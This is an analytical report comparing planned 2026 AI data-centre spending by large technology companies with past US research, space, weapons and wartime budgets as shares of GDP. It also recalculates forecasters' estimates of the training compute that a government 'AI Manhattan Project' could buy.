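| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The counts differ partly because companies treat leased equipment differently and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. Two of the plans have also risen. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon would spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These increases add around $40 billion to Wachter and Wachter's forecasts. If the Financial Times count started from similar figures, it would now be close to $765 billion.

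The share depends on this year's GDP, which Wachter and Wachter project at $31.5 trillion. At that level, $725 billion is 2.3 percent of GDP. Their projection is slightly low. If GDP grows by 5 percent a year from 2024, it will be about $32.2 trillion in 2026, and the share will still round to 2.3 percent. With the higher spending plans, it would be 2.4 percent. Either way, the four companies' capital expenditure is about a quarter larger, relative to the economy, than federal R&D was in 1964.

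Capital expenditure by the five companies in the table also grew much faster than federal research spending had, rising from 0.6 percent of GDP in 2022 to a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. The federal research share took eleven years, from 1953 to 1964, to rise by 1.15 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 3.4 percent of GDP, but none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year, so this estimate is much weaker evidence than the 2026 plans.

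The comparison with 1964 is looser than the percentages suggest. The companies report worldwide spending, so data centres in Ireland or Malaysia raise the ratio to American GDP. The totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The four companies spent $150 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. Subtracting that from $725 billion leaves $575 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, slightly below the 1964 peak. This correction is crude because some of the 2022 spending was for AI and some of the growth since then was not.

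A smaller error runs in the other direction, because the four-company figure leaves out other builders of AI data centres, including Oracle, xAI and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Wachter and Wachter put spending by xAI and four of the specialists at about $38 billion in 2025.

The companies' spending also differs in kind from federal research spending. The 1.86 percent of GDP spent in 1964 went mainly to people and materials to design, build and test things. Capital expenditure buys assets that last for years, so its closest federal counterpart is spending on research plant. Federal agencies committed $1.1 billion to research plant in fiscal 1964, or 0.16 percent of GDP. As a share of GDP, the companies' spending is about fourteen times as large, though the 1964 figure leaves out equipment that contractors bought for themselves. The companies also pay from revenue and borrowing,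 not taxes, so their plans do not by themselves set a limit on what a state could spend.

### How much of the computing is for research

Most of the machines in these data centres can be used either to develop AI models or to run them for customers. Only development resembles R&D. It includes training, in which a model learns from data, and the many smaller experiments that researchers run before and during a large training run.

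Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track this split and that governments collect the figures in confidence. For outsiders who want to estimate it, the paper points to work by Josh You of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. You's 2025 estimate, based on press reports about OpenAI's finances, is that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with around $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the R&D money paid for experiments and other development work, and only a small part for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

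On that estimate, research took about 70 percent of OpenAI's computing. The percentage does not apply directly to Amazon or Microsoft because they rent out much of their capacity, and their customers include banks and retailers that train no large models. They also use their own machines for search, advertising and office software. OpenAI's split may have changed since 2024, because more customers raise the cost of running its models and newer training methods need more computing.

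The next table shows how much the answer depends on the research portion. It uses a 2026 GDP of $32.2 trillion.

| Part of the spending that serves research | All $725 billion | Only the $575 billion above the 2022 level |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.56% of GDP | 0.45% of GDP |
| 50 percent | 1.13% | 0.89% |
| 71 percent, as at OpenAI in 2024 | 1.61% | 1.28% |
| 100 percent | 2.25% | 1.79% |

Research would have to account for 83 percent of the four companies' capital spending to match the 1964 federal share. That is very unlikely for the four together, because it is higher than the estimate for OpenAI, whose main business is developing models. Matching today's federal share of 0.63 percent would take 28 percent of the total, or 35 percent of the increase since 2022. That is plausible, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

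The division between research and commercial service is also less fixed for AI chips than it was for a wind tunnel or a missile test range. A company can move many of the chips that serve its customers to a training run within days, though it loses the revenue they would have earned. The 2.3 percent is therefore a better measure of how much computing the companies could turn to research than of how much research they pay for in a normal year.

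## How AI forecasters have used past research programmes

To estimate how much money could go into training a model, AI forecasters usually look to the Manhattan Project and Apollo rather than to federal research as a whole. The shares of GDP they take from these programmes mostly fall between 0.4 and 1 percent, well below the 1964 peak of 1.86 percent for all federal research. Some forecasters use the share as a ceiling on long-run spending, and others use it to estimate how much computing a crash government project could buy.

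### A ceiling of 1 percent

Much of this work goes back to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much training compute such a system might need, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. The second estimate depended partly on the most anyone would spend on a single training run.

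Cotra based her spending forecast for the first two decades on company finances. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasoning. She assumed a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The largest technology companies each held more than $50 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow 10 to 50 percent of their market value, so she thought one of them could put hundreds of billions into a project by 2040. She estimated that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computing for the final run, which left about $100 billion for the run itself. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending has to double about once every two and a quarter years, which Cotra rounded to two.

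Cotra used past research programmes only to limit how far spending on AI training could later grow. She put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo at about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. In a draft of her report, she concluded that a government could spend around 0.75 percent of GDP a year for about four years. She later raised this to 1 percent for five years, reasoning that transformative AI would probably be worth more, economically and strategically, than either programme. The project would then cost 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. If the final training run takes a fifth of that, it can cost up to 1 percent of GDP.

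The Apollo figure looks too high. All of NASA's spending on R&D and research plant peaked at about 0.75 percent of GDP, so four years of it could not have exceeded about 3 percent of one year's GDP, and Apollo was only half of NASA's spending. Cotra may have divided Apollo's total cost, usually put at about $25 billion, by a single year's GDP. Using 1964 GDP gives 3.7 percent. Her Manhattan Project figure is also well above the project's full appropriation, which was about 1 percent of GDP. The same steps would give a ceiling of about half a percent if they started from the 0.4 percent that each programme reached in its peak year.

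Halving the ceiling would have little effect on Cotra's forecast before 2040. If the American economy grew by 3 percent a year, as she assumed, $100 billion would be only about a quarter of one percent of GDP by then. She also considered tying the ceiling to world output, since a multinational company might spend the money. But she would then have wanted a lower percentage, because worldwide cooperation is harder. National GDP also offered more past cases for comparison.

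How fast spending rises matters much more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Their median forecast was that the most expensive AI experiment would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the group's forecasts in place of Cotra's. The probability that somebody could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 percent, and slower growth in spending was the biggest cause.

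Teams that gave higher forecasts often started, like Cotra, from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects. Lower forecasts mostly came from multiplying current costs by a modest factor. These soon proved too low, since by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates already included a training run that cost more than $35 million. This is some evidence against extrapolating from current costs when an industry is growing fast, though it does not show that 1 percent of GDP is the right upper limit.

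### From a ceiling to a crash programme

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, used the same two programmes to describe a single government project. They took the peak share of each as 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $80 billion a year when they wrote. They asked when spending that much would make a difference to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as humans at every cognitive task.

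Money speeds up a project only if people can divide the remaining work into parts and solve them at the same time. In Levin and Maas's example, the United States could have spent 4 or even 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which engineering problems to pay for. By 1942 physicists knew, and a huge budget became useful. Governments can also misjudge when a project is ready for large spending. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on something close to AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take.

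Levin and Maas chose the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme because both had a strategic urgency that other big science projects lacked. Those other projects had smaller budgets. The Large Hadron Collider had cost about $475 million a year to build, the ITER fusion reactor was expected to cost just under $2 billion a year, and the International Space Station had cost $11 billion to $15 billion a year. The 0.4 percent estimate therefore applies only to a government that sees AI as it once saw nuclear weapons.

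They also expected a project of this size to be effectively beyond the private sector, which was reasonable in 2020, when no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding. That expectation no longer holds, as Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, or about 0.7 percent of GDP, though not all of it is for AI.

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, also for Open Philanthropy, focuses more on the speed of change on the way to a ceiling. He builds on Cotra's framework, in which AI improves as developers use more training compute and better algorithms, and describes the approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. In his model,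 spending on training grows faster once investors and governments take notice, then levels off at a cap.

For a model like Davidson's, the growth rate of an earlier programme is at least as useful as its peak. During Apollo, NASA's spending on R&D and plant rose from 0.13 percent of GDP in fiscal 1961 to 0.73 percent in fiscal 1966, so its share of GDP grew about 41 percent a year. The capital expenditure of the five big technology companies has grown at the same rate from a much higher starting point, from 0.6 percent of GDP in 2022 to a planned 2.4 percent in 2026, without a government decision like Kennedy's to go to the Moon.

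In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used historical precedents to argue that much higher spending was plausible. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts total AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of American GDP. He puts peak spending on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, which he calls "surprisingly small". His own forecast is over seven times as large, so he also cites other precedents. The closest is private investment in British railways, which totalled about 40 percent of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, or around 4 percent a year. The others include American telecoms companies, which invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001, and wartime government borrowing.

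The forecast has held up well so far. Aschenbrenner expected world AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. The four largest companies plan to spend $575 billion more that year than they did in 2022, a rough measure of what they have added for AI. The comparison with railways also proved more informative than the one with the Manhattan Project, because private investors have provided nearly all the money. But even in 2024, he did not think money was the main obstacle to the largest clusters. Companies were having more trouble finding power, land and building permits.

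A year later, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treated a government-run project as one of four possible futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. In their "US National Project" scenario, which draws on the writing of Aschenbrenner and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Their summary lists seven challenges for such a project, which include avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and possible hardware or software limits, but not funding. So in their view, a government that could easily afford the project would still face most of the danger.

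### Epoch's calculation

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Epoch AI, July 2025), Berg and Ho went furthest in converting a historical share of GDP into an amount of computing. They imagined a project, started by the US government, that pools the private sector's AI computing and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They concluded that it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (FLOP) by the end of 2027, 500 times the estimated 4 × 10²⁶ used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known model at the time.

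One group of AI forecasters puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025. Their main calculation, which has five steps, instead uses their figure for all of NASA at the height of Apollo, 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80 percent, or about $195 billion a year, and the rest covers other costs.
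2. A dollar of hardware in the first year buys 2.2e10 operations per second, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips improve by 30 percent a year, so the same dollar buys 1.3 times as much in the second year and 1.69 times as much in the third. Adding up the three years (1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99) gives a total capacity of about 1.7e22 operations per second.
3. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform about 1.5e29 operations.
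4. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Berg and Ho assume that they achieve 40 percent of their maximum, which leaves 5.9e28.
5. The price in step 2 is for arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers the chips work twice as fast, and the result is about 1.2e29 FLOP.

Berg and Ho describe this as about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which they put at 2.1e25. The ratio is actually a little under 6,000. Their headline figure of 2e29 is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute.

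The headline figure is higher because they also used a second method, which estimates compute from chip sales. They extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, took the American share and added the hardware already in place, worth about $99 billion. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, against about 17 million in the first method, and a training run of around 3e29 FLOP. That training run seems a little high, because an H100 performs about 1e15 16-bit operations per second. With the first method's utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, 27 million of them would perform about 1.9e29 operations in 100 days.

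In the second method, Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, more than the $195 billion that the NASA share would provide. Their project therefore would not require the country to buy more chips than it otherwise would. Most of its advantage would come from pooling the chips under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimate would alone multiply the largest project's compute by four to five, equivalent to about a year's progress.

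### The same calculation at 1.86 percent

Every step in the first method is a multiplication, so compute is proportional to annual spending. The table changes only the share of GDP and keeps Berg and Ho's other assumptions, including their GDP of $30.5 trillion.

| Precedent | Percent of GDP | Billion dollars a year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4 | 122 | 5.9e28 |
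| NASA in fiscal 1966, with current GDP figures | 0.73 | 223 | 1.1e29 |
| NASA at its peak, as in Berg and Ho | 0.8 | 244 | 1.2e29 |
| Annual spending behind Cotra's ceiling | 1.0 | 305 | 1.5e29 |
| All federally funded R&D in 1964 | 1.86 | 567 | 2.8e29 |

Using the whole federal research effort of 1964 as the benchmark, instead of NASA alone, multiplies the compute by 2.3. The compute behind the largest models has been growing by a factor of four to five every year, and at that rate developers gain a factor of 2.3 in six or seven months. The full range in the table, from 0.4 to 1.86 percent, corresponds to only about a year of growth.

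Several technical assumptions matter about as much as the choice of precedent. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic in the last step doubles the result, as does switching from the Manhattan Project to NASA. A 200-day run would also double it. The choice between a share of 0.8 and 1 percent matters less.

The proportionality also stops holding at some point, because the formula leaves out the supply of chips and power. At 1.86 percent of GDP, the project would spend about $454 billion a year on hardware, nearly twice what Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend in total. Unless manufacturers could expand that quickly, much of the extra money would go to higher chip prices, as some of the federal research money of the 1960s probably went to higher pay for scientists. Berg and Ho list price effects among the difficulties they left out.

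### Weak points in the estimate

Berg and Ho assume that money and political support are plentiful, but they acknowledge other risks. A war over Taiwan, where manufacturers make most advanced AI chips, might prompt a government to start a project like this but could also cut off the chip supply. Developers also need time to test their methods at intermediate sizes before they risk a run hundreds of times larger than the last one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. The project also might never happen. On the other hand, their sales-based estimate leaves out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

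They conclude that power would not hold the project back. They estimate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 that New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it give its own orders priority, to direct equipment or electricity to the project.

Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. They list 40 percent utilisation among their power assumptions, which suggests that they reduced the chips' power use in the same proportion. But a chip that runs at 40 percent of its maximum arithmetic rate during training usually still draws most of its rated power. Without that reduction, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts, about twice the planned gas capacity. With spending at 1.86 percent of GDP, it would have the equivalent of 40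 million H100s and need about 11 gigawatts even on Berg and Ho's figures.

The formula also assumes that the project spends at its peak rate from the first year, which neither the Manhattan Project nor NASA did. If spending rose evenly from a third of the peak rate in the first year to the full rate in the third, the result would fall from 1.2e29 to about 8.6e28 FLOP. A 100-day run would have to start by late September to finish by the end of 2027, so some of the third year's chips would arrive too late. With only the first two years' chips, the run would reach about 6.8e28 FLOP, not much more than the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy in three years.

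### What has changed since July 2025

The economy has grown, so 0.8 percent of GDP is now about $258 billion instead of $244 billion. If chips have improved by 30 percent, as Berg and Ho projected, three years of spending starting in 2026 would buy about 1.6e29 FLOP at NASA's share and 3.8e29 at the 1964 research share. Both are 37 percent higher than the 2025 results.

Meanwhile, the compute of the largest ordinary training runs would have quadrupled if it followed the trend. A project with a fixed share of GDP therefore loses about nine months of its lead over the trend for each year it is delayed. Berg and Ho estimate that lead at around two years for a project that began in 2025. To stay far ahead of the companies, the government would have to start soon or spend a growing share of GDP.

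Private spending has changed most. In July 2025 Berg and Ho presented NASA's share of GDP as the mark of an exceptional national effort. In 2026 four companies plan to spend $725 billion, or 2.3 percent of GDP, which is nearly three times that share. The $575 billion they have added since 2022 is by itself slightly more than the $567 billion in the last row of the table. Not all of that money buys American computing for AI, so the total can't be treated as the budget for one training run. But a project that took over the companies' newest machines could have about as much computing power as one that spent the 1964 research share of GDP, with little new federal money.

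### What the choice of precedent assumes

A forecaster who uses 0.4 percent is assuming a single project with one goal that the government treats as urgent, which matches the phrase "AI Manhattan Project". The spending matches less closely, because most of the Manhattan budget went into two production sites, while an AI project would put most of its money into chips that lose much of their value within a few years.

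The 0.8 percent figure covers all of NASA, and only about half of the agency's budget went to Apollo. A national AI agency would probably have other work too, such as smaller experiments, safety research and running finished models for the military. Yet Berg and Ho assume that 80 percent of the budget goes to hardware and that all of this hardware is used for a single training run. If they had used only Apollo's half of NASA's budget, their result would be close to the Manhattan Project figure.

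Cotra's 1 percent limits the cost of one training run, priced at roughly what it would cost to rent the computers. By her 2022 estimate, a dollar would buy 3.8e18 FLOP in 2025. In Berg and Ho's formula, a dollar of first-year spending yields about 1.2e17 FLOP, roughly 30 times less. A factor of about 15 arises because Berg and Ho count the full purchase price of the machines but only 100 days of work, although they expect chips to last four years. The remaining factor of two comes from Cotra's lower price for computing. A ceiling of 1 percent on the final run is therefore much looser than a budget of 1 percent a year, and the two are not directly comparable.

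Forecasting AI spending from the 1964 share requires the largest extrapolation, because that share covers many unrelated programmes. To spend 1.86 percent of GDP on AI alone without cutting other research, the government would have to raise its total research share from about 0.6 to about 2.5 percent, well above the 1964 record. The forecasters who chose single projects avoided this problem, but they rely on two cases, which they picked for their size and which both succeeded. Neither the ITER reactor nor DARPA's early AI programme came close to 0.4 percent, so that figure is better evidence of what an urgent project can cost than of what a government will usually spend.

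## Research programme, weapons procurement or total war as the precedent

Governments have spent much larger shares of GDP on weapons than on research. The Pentagon's equipment purchases reached 2.6 percent of GDP in the 1960s and probably came close to 5 percent during the Korean War. Total military spending was about 37 percent of GDP in 1944. If a state treated AI as a weapon it needed in quantity, or as the centre of a war effort, a spending ceiling based on past research budgets could be far too low.

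### Procurement and war as shares of GDP

Weapons procurement is the purchase of finished military equipment, such as aircraft, ships, missiles and ammunition. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2003, Historical Tables* lists the Defense Department's procurement outlays starting in fiscal 1962. As a share of calendar-year GDP, they peaked in fiscal 1963 at 2.6 percent, or $16.6 billion, when the first large missile forces were entering service. The Vietnam War raised outlays to $23.3 billion in fiscal 1968, but their share of GDP was 2.5 percent because the economy had grown. During the military build-up under President Reagan, the share peaked at 1.7 percent in fiscal 1986 and 1987.

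For the 1950s, the closest figure to procurement comes from another table in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2003, Historical Tables*, which covers all defence spending on physical capital. This spending peaked at 5.5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1953, the last year of the Korean War. The table does not define the category, but it appears to combine weapons with construction. In fiscal 1987, for example, procurement and military construction together came to 1.8 percent of GDP, close to the table's 1.9 percent. Procurement alone was 82 to 87 percent of the listed share in fiscal 1963, 1968 and 1987, partly because statisticians have since revised GDP upward. At those ratios, Korean War procurement would have peaked at about 4.5 to 4.8 percent of GDP.

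National defence outlays were far larger in the Second World War, at $66.7 billion in fiscal 1943, $79.1 billion in 1944 and $83.0 billion in 1945, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*. That is 36 to 37 percent of GDP in all three years, using current GDP estimates for the same twelve months. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives more than 40 percent for 1943 and 1944, probably because it uses the national accounts instead of budget outlays. Equipment and construction took about 82 percent of the military budget in fiscal 1943, or 30.4 percent of GDP. Pay, food and transport made up most of the rest.

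The military build-ups for the Second World War and the Korean War were much faster than the growth of federal research. Defence spending on physical capital rose from 0.9 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 30.4 percent in fiscal 1943, and from 0.8 percent in fiscal 1950 to 5.5 percent in fiscal 1953. Federal research spending as a share of GDP took eleven years, from 1953 to 1964, to grow 2.6-fold.

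Weapons procurement is now a much smaller part of the economy. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $295.3 billion in discretionary funds for procurement and military research combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Defense Budget* (2026). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts the request for research, development, test and evaluation at $141.2 billion, which leaves about $154 billion for procurement, or 0.5 percent of GDP. An AI project that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would cost about $129 billion a year, or most of the procurement request.

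### The compute formula at each share

In Berg and Ho's formula, training compute is proportional to annual spending, so any of these shares can be the input. The table keeps their other assumptions, including three years of spending at the peak rate and a GDP of $30.5 trillion.

| Precedent | Percent of GDP | Billion dollars a year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4 | 122 | 5.9e28 |
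| Weapons procurement, fiscal 1986 | 1.7 | 519 | 2.5e29 |
| All federally funded R&D, 1964 | 1.86 | 567 | 2.8e29 |
| Weapons procurement, fiscal 1963 | 2.6 | 793 | 3.8e29 |
| Defence equipment and construction, fiscal 1953 | 5.5 | 1,678 | 8.1e29 |
| All military spending, fiscal 1944 | 37 | 11,285 | 5.5e30 |

The last figure is about 90 times the first. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the range equals about three years of growth. The 1964 research share and the procurement peaks of the 1960s and 1980s are so close that the choice among them hardly matters.

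The total-war result is hypothetical, because nobody could make that many chips. The project would spend about $9 trillion a year on hardware, compared with the $230 billion that Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend. It would acquire the equivalent of almost 800 million H100 chips. Even on Berg and Ho's low estimate of power use, these would draw about 215 gigawatts, more than two fifths of the average output of all American power stations. At full rated power, they would draw more than the entire output.

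The government also could not reach the Korean War figure in the short run. It would require $1.3 trillion a year for hardware, more than the $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect the five largest technology companies to invest in 2027, and their investment includes buildings and warehouses as well as chips. At 2.6 percent of GDP, the hardware bill would be about $630 billion, less than the four largest companies plan to invest in 2026. The industry might be able to supply that much, but only if the government displaced most of its other customers.

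A war economy might not help much within three years. In the Second World War, car makers could switch to tanks and aircraft engines, but no other kind of factory can switch to making advanced chips. New chip plants take years to build and depend on very few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain can each be carried out by only one to three companies worldwide, while each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government that spent a tenth of GDP on AI would therefore spend much of it on chip plants and power stations at first, and the compute would come later.

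### How the four kinds of spending differ

The percentages alone can't settle which precedent to use. The next table compares the four classes by what they bought and what sustained them.

| | Single research project | All federal research | Weapons procurement | Total war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | One new capability, with the plants and prototypes it needs | Many designs and general knowledge | Finished equipment in quantity | Equipment, bases, supplies and soldiers' pay |
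| When the need ends | When the project succeeds | When no new project replaces the old ones | When the rival stops competing, since stocks age | When the war ends |
| How long high spending lasted | A few years | Ten years above 1.5 percent of GDP | Twelve years above 3 percent, with construction | Three years above 25 percent, on equipment and construction |
| Threat behind it | A rival might get there first | A long military and technical rivalry | An arms race or a war abroad | The country itself at war |
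| Main limit besides money | Leading scientists and time | Trained researchers | Factory capacity | Labour and materials |

Threats account for more of the variation in military spending on equipment and construction than the price of any technology. In fiscal 1941, which ended five months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government spent 3.8 percent of GDP on this category, four times the previous year's share. A war the United States had not yet joined was therefore enough to raise this spending to twice the 1964 research share. It reached 30 percent only after the United States was attacked and declared war. In the 1980s, with no major war, it peaked at 1.9 percent.

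A race with a rival, a milder threat than total war, already figures in the politics of AI. Berg and Ho report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in November 2024. The commission's reasoning rests on such a race. In the past, races of this kind have supported spending of 0.4 percent of GDP on single projects and several times that on weapons.

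Whether a single success is enough may matter even more than the threat. The Manhattan Project achieved its goal in 1945, but the United States then built up and maintained a nuclear stockpile. By fiscal 1962, defence spending on atomic energy was $2.07 billion, or 0.34 percent of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1999, Historical Tables*, classes only $401 million of that as R&D. About four fifths went to weapons production and other work outside research, and the bombers and missiles cost extra. A forecaster in 1945 who treated the bomb purely as a research project would have missed most of its later cost.

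Long-lived weapons can also cost a great deal in total without taking a large share of GDP in any one year. Levin and Maas cite a projection that the F-35 fighter programme will cost the United States around $16 billion a year over 60 years. That is less than 0.1 percent of GDP a year, but the total is $960 billion, nearly 5 percent of GDP in the year they wrote. The Manhattan Project's entire appropriation was about 1 percent of a year's GDP. Levin and Maas use the F-35 to argue that governments pay heavily for strategic advantage, and that AGI would offer much more of it than an improved aircraft. The example is better evidence that governments will fund a programme for decades than that they would spend a large share of GDP on one at once.

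### The case for research

The case for using research as the precedent rests on three premises, each partly true: that a trained model is a design its owner can copy, that training resembles development, and that states have never spent more than about 2 percent of GDP on research.

#### A model is a design

A trained model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas an air force must pay for each additional bomber. On this view, the state has to pay for only one successful training run, much as it had to pay for one working bomb design, and the procurement budget is irrelevant.

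But a copy of a model needs chips to run. A state that wanted a million copies working at once, in laboratories or in military planning, would need a large stock of chips. As with aircraft, the number it needs depends on how much work it wants done and how much its rivals can do.

A training cluster can also supply that stock itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data, and running the model takes about two. A cluster that trained a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore process up to 300 trillion tokens with it in the next 100 days. The practical figure is lower, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than training does. Oak Ridge's only military use was making material for bombs, but an AI cluster can also run the models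 it trains, so buying one pays partly for research and partly for a deployed capability.

Thieves can also copy a trained model. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal hacking groups. If a rival stole the model, much of the remaining advantage would depend on who had more chips to run it. Poor security therefore strengthens the comparison with weapons procurement.

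The choice between research and procurement also depends heavily on how quickly a model loses its value. Because the largest training runs keep growing quickly, a state that trained the leading model one year would soon have to train a larger one to keep its position. That is closer to procurement, like replacing bombers, than to inventing the bomb. Early projects might also fail. Levin and Maas consider a case in which states attempt ten crash programmes and nine come too early. States would have to pay for each failure. But Levin and Maas also say that the first state with AGI might gain lasting dominance. In that case one success could be enough, and the single research project would be the better precedent.

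#### Training resembles development

Training a new kind of model fits the official definition of experimental development well. Developers use existing knowledge to make a new product, they don't know exactly how it will perform beforehand, and they usually revise the design after testing it. Serving a finished model to customers has none of these features.

However, the purpose of a project is a poor guide to what limits its budget. A shortage of scientists held back research in the Second World War, but most of an AI project's budget would go to hardware. A government can buy more chips without hiring another team of leading researchers, so a shortage of researchers would limit the budget only at a much higher level of spending.

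The Manhattan Project, the research precedent forecasters favour, divided its budget in a similar way, with more than four fifths going to two production sites. This makes it a better match for AI than most research programmes. But because the resemblance is largely to factory construction, it is harder to argue that research budgets set the limit for state spending on AI.

Compute still isn't a perfect substitute for researchers. Developers must run some of their smaller tests one after another, while construction is easier to speed up. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, where 16 months would usually be considered very fast. If experiments took longer than construction, a government that doubled its hardware budget would get a larger cluster but wouldn't finish a model in half the time. Time would then limit an AI project much as it limited wartime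 research, though at a far higher level of spending.

#### States have never paid more than about 2 percent

This is roughly correct for the United States, depending on how spending is counted, but it partly reflects American institutions. Total American R&D, public and private, was 2.79 percent of GDP in 1964, and a state that owned all its companies would have had to pay for all of it.

A past maximum is also a poor guide to the limit on future spending when conditions change. In 1940, federal research spending had never been much above 0.07 percent of GDP in peacetime, but by 1964 it had reached 27 times that share. The share then fell because the government's priorities changed, so the 1964 peak does not show the most the country could afford.

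The government can find more money in an emergency. According to the budget office's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, federal outlays rose from a fairly stable level of around 21 percent of GDP to 30.8 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. That increase of roughly ten points in one year, without a war, is good evidence of how much Congress will borrow. But much of the money went to households and companies, and sending payments is much easier than obtaining chips, so the pandemic is a poor guide to how fast a government can acquire equipment.

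The 1964 total of 1.86 percent of GDP covered many projects, and no single project on record has received more than about 0.4 percent. The total is therefore too high as a prediction of what a state would pay for a single AI project, though it may be too low as a limit on what a state could pay.

### How the budget would classify an AI cluster

Accounting rules determine whether AI spending would appear in the research statistics. The budget office's Circular A-11 requires any agency with more than $10 million a year in R&D funding to report how much goes to basic research, applied research, experimental development, research facilities and capital equipment for research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics builds its tables from these reports. The federal budget has no separate R&D account, and most research money is part of general programme funding, so the classification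 depends on what the money is for.

The definitions do not mention AI clusters. Applied to the likely parts of a government AI project, they give roughly the following results.

| Spending | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and power connections for a cluster that trains experimental models | Research plant | Major equipment and infrastructure for an R&D programme |
| Researchers' pay, electricity and maintenance for that cluster | Conduct of R&D | Running costs of research facilities |
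| A cluster that runs finished models for soldiers or officials | Procurement or other non-research equipment | The machines serve operations |
| Upgrades to a model already in military service | Outside R&D | The Pentagon's operational system development no longer counts |
| Licences for commercial models | Outside R&D | Buying a finished product |
| Rented computing for experiments and training | Probably conduct of R&D | A running cost of research |

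The last row is the least certain, because the definitions don't cover rented computing. The running costs of research equipment count as R&D, and a rental bill for the same work would most naturally be classified the same way.

A cluster used for both research and daily operations would be harder to classify. An agency might train a model on it for 100 days and then run the model for the rest of the year. The definitions contain no rule for dividing the cluster's cost, so the agency would have to choose a main purpose or split the cost. It might also classify a cluster as research plant when it ordered the chips and later find that most of the computing served daily operations. Because every R&D activity belongs to only one budget function, a research cluster paid for by the Pentagon would count as defence even if civilian scientists used half of it.

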